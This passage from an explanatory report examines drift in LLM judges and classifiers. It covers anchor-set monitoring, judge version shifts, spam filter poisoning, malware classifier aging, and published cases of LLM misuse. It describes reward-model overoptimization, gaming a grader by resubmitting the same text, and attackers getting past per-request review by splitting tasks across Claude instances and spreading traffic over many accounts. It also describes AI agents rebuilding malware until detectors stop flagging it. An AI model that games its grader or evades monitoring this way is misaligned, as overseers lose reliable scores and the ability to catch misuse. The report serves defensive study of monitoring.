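The comparison with human grades is also weak. It measures what share of the reports that teaching assistants had graded B or lower also fell in the model's bottom fifth. The share was 42% for separate grading and 33% and 25% for the two conversations, probably 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12. When the cutoff was the bottom two-fifths, separate grading and reverse order were both at 50%.

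Their advice to start a fresh session for each batch of reports is sensible, but reports within a batch could still influence one another. A new session for every report would avoid that.

### When the standard stays put and the work moves

A grader with fixed parameters and no memory can still reward a slow drift if a person or language model keeps revising work to raise its score. The writer makes a small change, keeps it if the score rises, and tries again. Each version looks much like the last, but this process favors anything that raises the score, including features that people don't value.

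Developers also train language models against automated graders. One such grader, a reward model, learns from examples of which answers people prefer and then scores new answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and each step changes the language model only slightly. Researchers use the term reward-model overoptimization for what results when training continues past the point where higher scores mean better answers.

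Any consistent bias in the grader pushes the revisions in one direction. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* cites earlier work that found LLM judges have biases related to answer length and favor their own output. It also cites a survey that lists twelve kinds of bias.

A small calculation shows how such a bias can stay hidden at first. Let x be the amount of detail added to a text. Suppose people like detail up to a point, so their rating changes by x − x²/2, while the grader's score changes by x − x²/4, which peaks at twice as much added detail. Each revision adds 0.1 to x.

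| Revisions | Change in grader's score | Change in human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.44 | +0.38 |
| 10 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| 15 | +0.94 | +0.38 |
| 20 | +1.00 | 0.00 |

After five revisions, the human rating and the grader's score have risen by nearly the same amount, so someone who checked then would probably conclude that the grader was reliable. The human rating peaks at the tenth version and falls back to its starting level over the next ten revisions, while the grader's score keeps rising. No single revision changes either rating by more than about 0.1. The formulas are only an illustration. Real graders may diverge from people much sooner, much later or not at all, and finding out which requires human ratings of the revised work.

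Selection can have a similar effect without any revisions. Suppose a model writes several answers and the grader picks the one it scores highest. If true quality and the grader's errors are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, half of the gain in score is real and half is error. The winner's score overstates its quality by about 0.7 standard deviations on average with 4 answers, and by about 1.8 with 100. Quality still improves in this case, so a growing gap between score and quality doesn't always mean that the work is getting worse. Quality falls only if the features that the grader overrates come at the expense of quality.

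This kind of drift resembles hostile drift because its direction depends on the particular grader's weaknesses, but it can happen without anyone intending it. CUSUM would detect the rising scores, but the rise would look like an improvement in the work. An anchor set wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the grader would still give the old items the same scores. A second grader can help if it has different biases and nobody is optimizing against it.

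### What a fresh context removes

Grading each item in a new session keeps earlier scores and submissions from influencing an LLM judge, because the judge never receives them. This is more dependable than warning the judge to ignore them, which had mixed results. People can't start afresh in the same way. Levari's participants could take a break after every 50 dots, and their standards still shifted.

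Even if every session is new, an LLM judge may be inconsistent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b graded the same 180 student reports three times with no history, and Zhou and colleagues rated the agreement between its runs as poor. Separate grading also did not bring the models' grades close to those of the teaching assistants. Of the reports that the assistants had graded B or lower, Grok placed between 24% and 31% in its bottom fifth, compared with 20% expected by chance.

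A fresh session also doesn't help if the misleading information arrives with the item. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* cites an experiment in which agreement fell from 95% to 15% when researchers attributed the same text to different sources. An operator can remove an author's name or an old score before grading, but can't remove a bias toward long answers without changing the grader or the criteria.

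Fresh sessions can make it easier to game a grader by resubmitting the same text. Suppose a text deserves 3.7, the acceptance threshold is 4.0, and the judge's scores vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.3. Unchanged, the text has a 16% chance of passing on any one attempt and a 50% chance of passing at least once in four. If the session instead includes the text's earlier failures, and this lowers later scores by 0.41, as it did on average for GPT-4.1, the chance of passing within four attempts is only about 18%. Setting the judge to always give the same text the same score would prevent this, but a writer could reintroduce the variation by rewording the text slightly.

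An operator can keep the history out of the judge's context, so that the judge grades every version as if it were the first. Software outside the judge can still use the history to limit the number of attempts or to require a higher score after each failure.

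## Experiments that separate a change in the work from a change in the grader

When the average score of a stream moves, the work may have changed, the grader may have changed, or both. Suppose the average falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The work may have become worse by 0.05, or the grader may have become stricter by 0.05. The work could even have improved by 0.05 while the grader became stricter by 0.10. In each case

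change in average score = change in the work + change in the grader

The scores depend on both the work and the grader, so neither a longer record of the same scores nor a better alarm can show which one changed.

Separating the two changes requires different graders to score some of the same items. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression that treats the grader and the model that wrote the answer as separate predictors. In one of its simulated examples, a person and an automated grader both score answers from two models. The regression can then estimate both that the automated grader is stricter and that one model's answers are better. This wouldn't work if the old grader had scored only January's answers and the new grader only June's, because the grader and the answers would have changed together and no regression could estimate how much of the difference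 in scores came from each.

In a continuing stream, an anchor set can provide the overlap. The grader rescores this fixed set of items at intervals, and their human labels stay the same.

### Two monitors and a rule

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested an anchor set on a common arrangement, in which LLM judges score the output of an AI product. The system works as follows:

1. A cheap judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every item.
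2. A strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, costs eight times as much per call and scores only a random sample, 30% of items in the main experiments. The system uses these scores to correct the cheap ones.
3. The main monitor runs a betting test (a test martingale) for each combination of topic and grading criterion. It looks for evidence that the strong judge's average score has fallen more than 0.05 below normal, on a scale from 0 to 1.
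4. At every fifth item, the strong judge also scores an item drawn at random from 200 anchors, which the operator set aside before monitoring began.
5. A second monitor runs betting tests on the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels for the anchors. For each criterion, one test bets that the judge has become stricter and another that it has become more lenient.
6. A rule combines the alarms. If only the anchor monitor raises an alarm, or if it does so before the main monitor or within W items after it, the verdict is that the judge has changed. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor doesn't follow within W items, the verdict is that the work has changed.

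The anchor monitor runs ten tests (five criteria, two directions). An alarm limit of 100 for each test keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 10%, by the betting argument described earlier. The main monitor runs 30 tests (five criteria, six topics), so it needs a limit of 300 for the same 10% bound.

The anchors' text and labels are fixed, so a change in the product can't affect them. Apart from chance, only a change in the judge can move the gap. This assumes that the judge scores each anchor in a fresh session, since earlier scores in its context could also shift the result.

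The human labels matter less here than they seem to, because they never change and so cancel out when the monitor compares the average gap now with the average gap at the start. Subtracting them still reduces the noise from drawing easy anchors at one time and hard ones at another. They are also needed to check whether a new judge's scores are closer to people's scores than the old judge's were, which can't be determined from the old judge's scores alone.

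### Why the anchors have to be faster

Both monitors use the strong judge's scores. If the judge becomes stricter, scores fall and the main monitor may raise an alarm even though the work hasn't changed. The rule gives the wrong verdict if that alarm comes more than W items before the anchor monitor's alarm.

Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 items drawn from 1,498 human-rated chatbot answers, with the change at item 300. A second set of streams used rated summaries. For each type of judge change, Li ran 60 streams in which only the judge changed and 60 in which the work also became worse. Li counted a verdict that the judge had changed as correct in all 120.

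| Change in the judge | Anchors | W | Correct, chatbot answers | Correct, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drop of 0.25 | 50, one scored every 20 items | 50 | 22 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Simulated drop of 0.25 | 200, one scored every 5 items | 50 | 120 | 114 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one scored every 5 items | 50 | 91 | 115 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one scored every 5 items | 150 | 102 | 119 |
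| Stricter prompt | 200, one scored every 5 items | 300 | 110 | 120 |

With the sparse anchors, the anchor monitor typically took more than 400 items to raise an alarm. The main monitor usually raised its alarm first, and the system then attributed the change to the work rather than the grader.

Having the strong judge score more items for the main monitor can lead to more wrong verdicts. In a smaller test with the stricter prompt, raising the share of items it scored from 10% to 30% raised the share of wrong verdicts from 7% to 33%. To counter this, the operator also has to score anchors more often or choose a larger W. A larger W requires no extra judging of new work, but the operator has to wait longer before concluding that the work has become worse.

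The stricter prompt told the judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower of two marks when in doubt. It lowered the average mark by up to 0.15 for chatbot answers and up to 0.23 for summaries. The rule did better on summaries because bigger changes in the judge are easier to attribute.

Li also replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a real version change that raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The anchor monitor raised an alarm in 60 of 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. Another comparison in the paper gives 58 rather than 60 for the chatbot answers, apparently because two alarms came before the change. The rule never classified this change as a change in the work, but that is weak evidence that the rule is reliable, because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

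In 53 of the 110 correct verdicts for the stricter prompt, the work had also become worse, but the verdict didn't include this. Li designed the rule this way because the main monitor's evidence is unreliable once the judge has changed. An operator who gets this verdict still has to recalibrate the judge and then check the work again. When only the work had become worse, the rule detected it in 41 of 60 streams of chatbot answers and 56 of 60 streams of summaries.

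Li compared the anchor monitor with what Li calls standard industry practice, a rolling significance test at the 5% level repeated after every anchor score. The rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams of chatbot answers, compared with 3% for the betting test. In the streams with a change, 16 of the rolling test's 60 alarms came before the change. A Page–Hinkley detector, which is a form of CUSUM, had an 8% false alarm rate after calibration. But it also detected the real version change only 8% of the time, so an alarm was almost no evidence of that change.

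### What pooling hides

The main monitor needs separate tests for each topic because a decline may affect only one. If scores fall by 0.24 in one of six equally common topics, the overall average falls by only 0.04. A monitor that ignores drops of up to 0.05 won't reliably detect this, however much data it collects.

In Li's experiment, only the creative writing answers became worse. They became less helpful in a way that the cheap judge couldn't detect. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the milder version of this decline, even when the strong judge scored 30% of items. Separate tests for each topic detected it about 73% of the time with the same sampling.

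The anchor monitor pools its six topics because dividing 200 anchors among them would leave about 33 for each and require a higher alarm limit. Li accepts that pooling makes the monitor less likely to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as answers about code.

### Putting old and new scores on one scale

If the new judge scores the anchors 0.1 lower on average, the operator could correct for the change by adding 0.1 to all the new judge's scores. This works only if the change is about the same for all items, or at least depends on the score in a simple way.

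Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with 14,882 calls to LLM judges. In most of the calls, old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same research proposals. The 348 proposals came from machine-learning conference submissions, and 48 of them served as anchors. Zhang and Yang later added a pair of OpenAI models.

| Replacement | Average shift on anchors | Average shift on other proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed |
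|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | – |

The shifts are in standard deviations. Some of the changes in the top 30% were due to chance, because a judge that scores the same proposals twice won't choose exactly the same ones. Replacing the model changed more of the selection than scoring again with the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

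Qwen's average score shifted by nearly the same amount on the anchors and the other proposals. A correction estimated from 40 or more ordinary proposals typically removed at least three-quarters of that shift, but even one fitted to all the ordinary proposals accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed. Two proposals with the same old score could get different new scores, which no formula based only on the old score can reproduce.

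With Gemma, the direction of the change depended on the proposal's quality. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the strongest. These changes largely cancelled out on average, so adding a constant to every score would make many scores less comparable.

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the ordinary proposals the same score. It still wrote a different justification for each proposal, so someone reading a few might not have noticed the problem. No correction to the identical scores can recover the differences between those proposals. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model didn't have this problem when it reviewed code.

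Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 calls before an operator switches judges. If the new version gives more than half of the anchors the same score, or barely separates good anchors from flawed ones, the operator shouldn't use it. If the old and new versions' rankings differ by more than those from repeated runs of one version, the operator should rescore the old work or keep the old judge. A correction is suitable only if the scores have moved but the ranking hasn't. The researchers chose the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, and they studied only three main replacements, which is too few to show how often each problem occurs.

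A newer judge isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on four datasets. According to Zhang and Yang's summary, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up robustly improved accuracy, and successive releases of the MiniMax model did not.

### What correction can do for essay scores

*LLM Judges as Raters* reports a similar limit for essay scoring. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five model upgrades changed the average score by +45, −133, −19, +125 and −71 points, so the direction wasn't predictable, even within one model family.

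Calibrating each version of the judge to human scores makes averages from different versions comparable. In a simulation, a class whose writing hadn't changed appeared to decline by 133 points when the judge was upgraded. Calibrating both versions on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false decline to about zero on average, though a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points either way.

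Individual results remained unreliable after correction. Subtracting each judge's average error lowered the typical error on an essay from 191 points to 160, and a straight-line correction lowered it to 154. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. Afterward it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong. The human scores came from online practice platforms and also contain errors, which account for some of the disagreement.

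Detecting an upgrade took much less data. The study compared two versions' scores on the same 20 essays and detected four of the five upgrades at least 86% of the time. The score difference on a single essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the mean difference over 20 essays had a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. The 19-point change was therefore hard to distinguish from noise, and detecting it took about 100 essays.

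The operator should store the old version's scores on the anchors while that version is still available. During the essay study, the provider withdrew access to one judge between the Portuguese and English parts. The researchers noticed when it refused all 12 fixed essays they used to check each judge's identity.

### A change that fills a tenth of the data

Some systems use a panel of models instead of a single judge, and a change in one or two members can be hard to see. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, studied panels of three language models that discuss a question and agree on an answer. These panels did not grade work, but the monitoring problem is similar. The system weights each member's vote based on its past accuracy, estimated from questions with known answers.

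The researchers made two of the three members hostile partway through the period used to estimate the weights. They then measured how much each member's pattern of right and wrong answers had changed. Two periods with no change in behavior typically differed by 0.033 through chance. When the hostile behavior filled a tenth of the new period, the difference was 0.036, indistinguishable from this noise. When it filled a fifth, the difference was 0.074, more than twice the noise level.

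The system keeps giving high weight to members that used to be reliable. When those members turned hostile only after the weights had been set, one version of the system answered 17% of questions correctly, compared with 37% for a simple majority vote. The measure of change averages over the whole period and ignores the order of the answers, so earlier answers dilute a recent change. CUSUM might detect the change sooner.

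### Repeated papers in educational testing

Testing organizations faced this problem with human graders long before LLM judges existed. They mix essays with agreed scores into a grader's ordinary work, usually without identifying them, and retrain or remove graders whose scores are too far from the agreed ones. To compare results between years, they also have current graders score a sample of papers from an earlier year, as in the US National Assessment of Educational Progress. Control charts of average scores and of agreement between graders help supervisors notice smaller changes, and the same methods apply to automated essay scorers. The refinery laboratory's weekly control sample served the same purpose.

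LLM judges differ in severity much more than trained human graders do. On four sets of English essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the average scores of two trained graders differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing 11 models with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but after adjustment for this, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much. An exam board can often replace one trained grader with another without much effect on the average score, but it can't assume the same when it replaces one model with another.

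A person's standard may shift gradually, so human graders need repeated papers throughout the grading period. But a hosted model usually changes for every item at once, when the supplier updates it. Li's streams and the version studies tested only such sudden changes.

Small updates can still add up to a slow drift. Ten updates that each lower the average by 10 points would lower it by 100, but each step is smaller than the standard error of a 20-essay comparison. The operator should therefore compare every version with the original anchor scores, not just with the previous version.

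### When anchors stop resembling the work

Fixed anchors become less useful as the work changes. A shift in their scores still means that the judge has changed, but the judge can also change in ways that don't affect them. Suppose an operator chose short essays as anchors when most essays were short, but most are now long. If an update makes the judge more lenient toward long essays only, the anchor scores will stay the same while the scores for current work rise. The operator would then wrongly conclude that the writing had improved.

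Anchors can give a wrong estimate even when they are new. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, the anchors overstated Gemma's shift nearly threefold and understated the shift between the two GPT models by more than a third. Zhang and Yang had chosen half of the anchors for being clearly sound or clearly flawed, so the set contained more extreme cases than ordinary work does.

The human labels can become outdated too. If people's idea of a good answer changes, the gap between the judge and the old labels no longer measures the judge's error. Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically but leaves open how often. If the anchor set is public, its items and labels may also enter the training data of a later judge, which might then reproduce the labels instead of grading the work.

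Replacing all the anchors at once would erase the record of how the judge had changed. It is safer to replace a few at a time and have the same version of the judge score both the old and new items. The people who label the new anchors should also relabel some of the old ones without seeing the earlier labels, because their standard may have changed too.

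## Observations of deployed systems

Attackers try to shift what deployed filters accept, and classifiers become less accurate over time when no one maintains them. Most of the evidence about live systems comes from the companies that run them, and these companies choose which cases to publish.

### False feedback to Gmail

Gmail users can report a message as spam or as legitimate, and the spam filter learns from these reports. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Google researcher Elie Bursztein describes spammers who report huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to shift the filter's boundary. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

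These were poisoning attempts, but each was a burst of false feedback, which is much easier to spot than slow drift. Bursztein doesn't give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt got more spam delivered. The episode therefore shows that well-organized opponents try to shift a filter through its retraining, but not whether they could succeed by doing so slowly.

Bursztein recommends three safeguards:

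- Limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses, for example by capping each user's reports or giving less weight to each additional one.
- Compare each newly trained model with the previous one on the same traffic before release.
- Require each new model to classify a fixed set of known attacks and normal content correctly.

A cap on each user works only as well as the operator can tell users apart. Bursztein notes that similar limits elsewhere have encouraged a black market in fake accounts and hijacked computers.

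When an operator compares each model with its predecessor, the reference changes with every release. Suppose the operator rejects any new model that changes more than 1% of verdicts. An opponent who can change 0.5% with each weekly release would pass every check, yet could change up to 26% of verdicts within a year. The fixed test set avoids this weakness, but, like an anchor set, it can reveal a shift only in the kinds of item it contains.

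### Kaspersky's test of its own filter

False feedback can also make a filter block legitimate mail. The cybersecurity company Kaspersky tested this on its own product DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds suspicious messages while the company updates its spam rules. The researchers poisoned samples of training data rather than the live filter. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes the test.

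DeepQuarantine uses only a message's technical headers, and its training labels come automatically from the rest of the spam filter. In a hypothetical attack, someone who wants a rival company's mail held back sends obvious spam with headers that resemble the rival's. The rest of the filter labels these messages as spam, and DeepQuarantine's network learns to associate such headers with spam.

| Version of the attack | Poison needed | Precision and recall | Found by comparing old and new scores |
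|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated headers | About 5% of the training data | Almost unchanged | Yes |
| Headers with a marker tied to the release date | 0.1% | Almost unchanged | Yes |
| The same marker, set for a year later | – | Almost unchanged | No |

With 100 million training messages, 5% is 5 million messages, which Kaspersky expects its monitoring would probably notice. But 0.1% is only 100,000.

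Precision is the share of the model's spam verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of all spam it catches. Both hardly changed because the researchers had put the same share of poisoned messages in the test data. Those messages really were spam, so a model that had learned to distrust the headers judged them correctly. Its mistakes on the rival's real mail had little effect because that mail was a small part of the total.

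Standard statistical tests didn't help much, because large samples showed significant differences even between two models trained on clean data, and small samples often contained none of the targeted mail. The researchers instead compared the old and new models' scores on legitimate mail using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. They judged this distance against the distances between clean models trained in different periods.

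This method treats the usual amount of change between periods as normal, which prevents false alarms from natural drift. But an opponent could avoid detection by moving the scores by no more than that amount in each release. Kaspersky tested only single rounds of retraining, so its results don't show how much such an opponent could achieve over many rounds.

A fixed test set that included the rival's real mail could have revealed the undelayed attacks. Kaspersky was less enthusiastic about fixed sets because mail keeps changing and it is unclear how long a set stays representative.

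### How malware classifiers age

Natural drift is easier to study in malware than in most other fields because researchers have large archives of dated files. They train a classifier on files up to a certain date and test it on later ones. In 2019, Pendlebury and colleagues used a framework called TESSERACT to show that splitting the files at random can make a classifier look more accurate than it would be in use, because it can train on files newer than the ones in the test.

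*LAMDA* (2025) contains just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, including 1,380 malware families. It was built to measure how classifiers' performance declines, because most earlier collections were not designed for that.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when a drift detector signals a change. The 400 experiments covered four kinds of classifier and 20 combinations of malware families. Retraining on a signal was much more accurate than never retraining. It was only slightly less accurate than regular retraining and required fewer new models.

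The choice of drift detector also mattered. One detector grouped the files from two consecutive batches into clusters, then checked whether the quality of the clusters changed from one pair of batches to the next. Another learned the region where most files lay and tracked the ratio of files outside it to files inside it. The second generally did better, perhaps partly because the first compared neighboring periods, which can hide a slow change.

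These experiments support retraining, but they don't give operators a rate of decline they could apply to another product. The experiments replay archived files, so their results depend on which malware families the archive contains. The timing is also approximate, because researchers rarely know a malware file's creation date and instead use the date it was last modified or collected. If files from one sudden change enter the archive over several months, the change will look gradual.

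According to *Trident* (2026), the usual way to keep a classifier current is to have experts periodically label new files and then retrain it, which works but is slow and expensive. In their poisoning experiments, Yang and colleagues left a one-month gap between the original training data and the test files to allow time for retraining. A deployed model would have a similar lag, so even a regularly updated classifier always classifies files somewhat newer than those it was trained on.

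The measured decline in malware classifiers' performance reflects both natural and hostile drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) attributes drift mainly to new functions, adaptation to new environments and obfuscation, which disguises code. Malware would acquire new functions even if nobody were trying to detect it, but obfuscation is often a response to detectors. *Trident* cites evidence that malware developers submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner detects them. In 2018, Bursztein described criminals selling this kind of testing as a service.

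By 2026 some attackers had automated the process of changing malware to evade detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt any detected malware until the products no longer flagged it. Anthropic warns that such attackers could in theory change their tools faster than defenders can write new detections. If so, the decline in classifier performance measured on older files may understate the decline classifiers face now.

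Content moderation is harder to test this way because both the posts and the rules change. A post that was acceptable when a moderator labeled it may break the current policy, so old labels can be wrong even if the classifier and the language have stayed the same.

### Misuse spread over ordinary requests

Companies that host language models have reported that some attackers split harmful work into requests that each look ordinary. This is usually task splitting rather than slow drift, but it exploits the same weakness in per-item review.

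The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Their software kept track of the overall plan and divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, which did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Claude worked without the wider context, and each task looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also claimed to be testing defenses for security firms.

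The campaign's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, far more than a person could make by hand. A campaign that ran at human speed would have been harder to notice.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. One espionage group used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalog. The median was 16, but several low-risk users had used more than 30, so the variety of the group's requests would not have singled it out. The group stood out for how it chained the techniques together.

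In other cases, the evidence was in the history of a few accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used a few ChatGPT accounts. The model refused direct requests for malicious code but supplied components that also had legitimate uses. The developer reworked the same code across several conversations, which OpenAI interpreted as a sign of ongoing development. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes influence-operation accounts that asked for routine help, such as extracting usernames and removing links. The same accounts asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed how the operation kept itself secret.

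Some campaigns were visible only across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, and a typical prompt asked for expert data analysis. The campaigns were recognizable because near-copies of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

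A later operation spread its traffic even more thinly. Anthropic found that over ten days in 2026, one of these companies sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged about 55 requests, or five or six a day, so a per-account volume limit would have been almost useless.

Stolen accounts also complicate monitoring based on an account's history. An activist who attacked European political organizations in 2026 worked entirely through stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, and rotated them so that the requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners. A monitor that used each account's history as its reference set would have compared the activist's requests with the owner's. This could make the change easier to see on a quiet account but harder on a busy one.

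Even complete conversations sometimes look harmless. A Chinese company advertised its more than 20 dating apps as fully human but used Claude to play thousands of fictional people on them. In two weeks, these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. Claude's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in a conversation. To detect the deception, a monitor would have needed information about the business, such as its advertising.

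Reviewing single messages is still useful. In May 2026, a classifier blocked one request for help with a grant application about dangerous virus research. Anthropic then investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers in unsupported countries access to the company's models. Other investigations began with tips, including one from OpenAI. The published cases therefore don't show that sequence-level monitoring found most of the misuse.

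### How long the operations lasted

Operators seldom publish the date of the first harmful request, so the available times measure different things. For example, CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* also covers an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to refine articles for real news outlets. OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles published under seven false names.

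| Operation | Published time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign | 10 days | Investigation after detection |
| Dating apps | 2 weeks | Period for which Anthropic gives figures |
| Criminals using one stolen key | About 3 weeks | Use of the key |
| Activist using stolen keys | 1 month | Length of the campaign |
| Iranian articles | About 15 months | Span over which the articles appeared |

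None of these is a detection delay as defined for the monitors in earlier sections. Anthropic says it caught one distillation campaign while it was still active, before the company behind it had released the model it was training. By then the campaign had already collected more than 13 million exchanges.

Detection doesn't necessarily end an operation either. The operator of the platform for virus researchers regained access within days of the bans. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in another distillation campaign, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts.

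### Cases that nobody noticed

Published cases can't show how common drift or misuse is, because nobody reports the cases that go unnoticed. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That count is consistent with a total of about 50 networks if the company found and reported 80% of them, or about 400 if it found and reported 10%.

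Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection alone could explain the whole rise if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at finding riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. They also selected only accounts with enough detail to classify, which could affect the mix. The shift toward more hands-on attack techniques supports their view that the risk really rose, but that evidence comes from the same selected accounts.

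Published detection times can make detection look faster than it is. Suppose every campaign lasts ten weeks and an operator has a 5% chance of noticing it each week. The operator will notice about 40% of campaigns, after an average of about five weeks. Someone who saw only those cases might conclude that detection takes five weeks, although the operator never noticed the other 60%.

This selection probably underrepresents slow drift in particular. Gmail's attackers sent bursts of reports, the espionage group made several requests per second, and the distillation campaigns involved millions of exchanges. An opponent who makes small changes over a year is less likely to appear in such reports, whether because few opponents try it or because few get caught. Anthropic also describes its 2026 cases as notable and novel rather than typical.

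The cases don't provide a false-alarm rate either. To calculate one, an operator would have to publish how many harmless accounts it had flagged or investigated. Anthropic's 2026 report comes closer to this with a search of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search covered harmless as well as suspicious work, but only from users Anthropic could link to those institutions.

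A random audit would give a better estimate of frequency. If reviewers examined the full histories of 3,000 randomly chosen accounts and found no misuse, the operator could be 95% confident that the share of accounts with misuse was below about 0.1%, assuming the reviewers would have recognized any misuse they saw. A service with 10 million accounts could still have nearly 10,000 such accounts. The audit would also have to link related accounts, since one account's history may contain only a harmless-looking fragment of the misuse.
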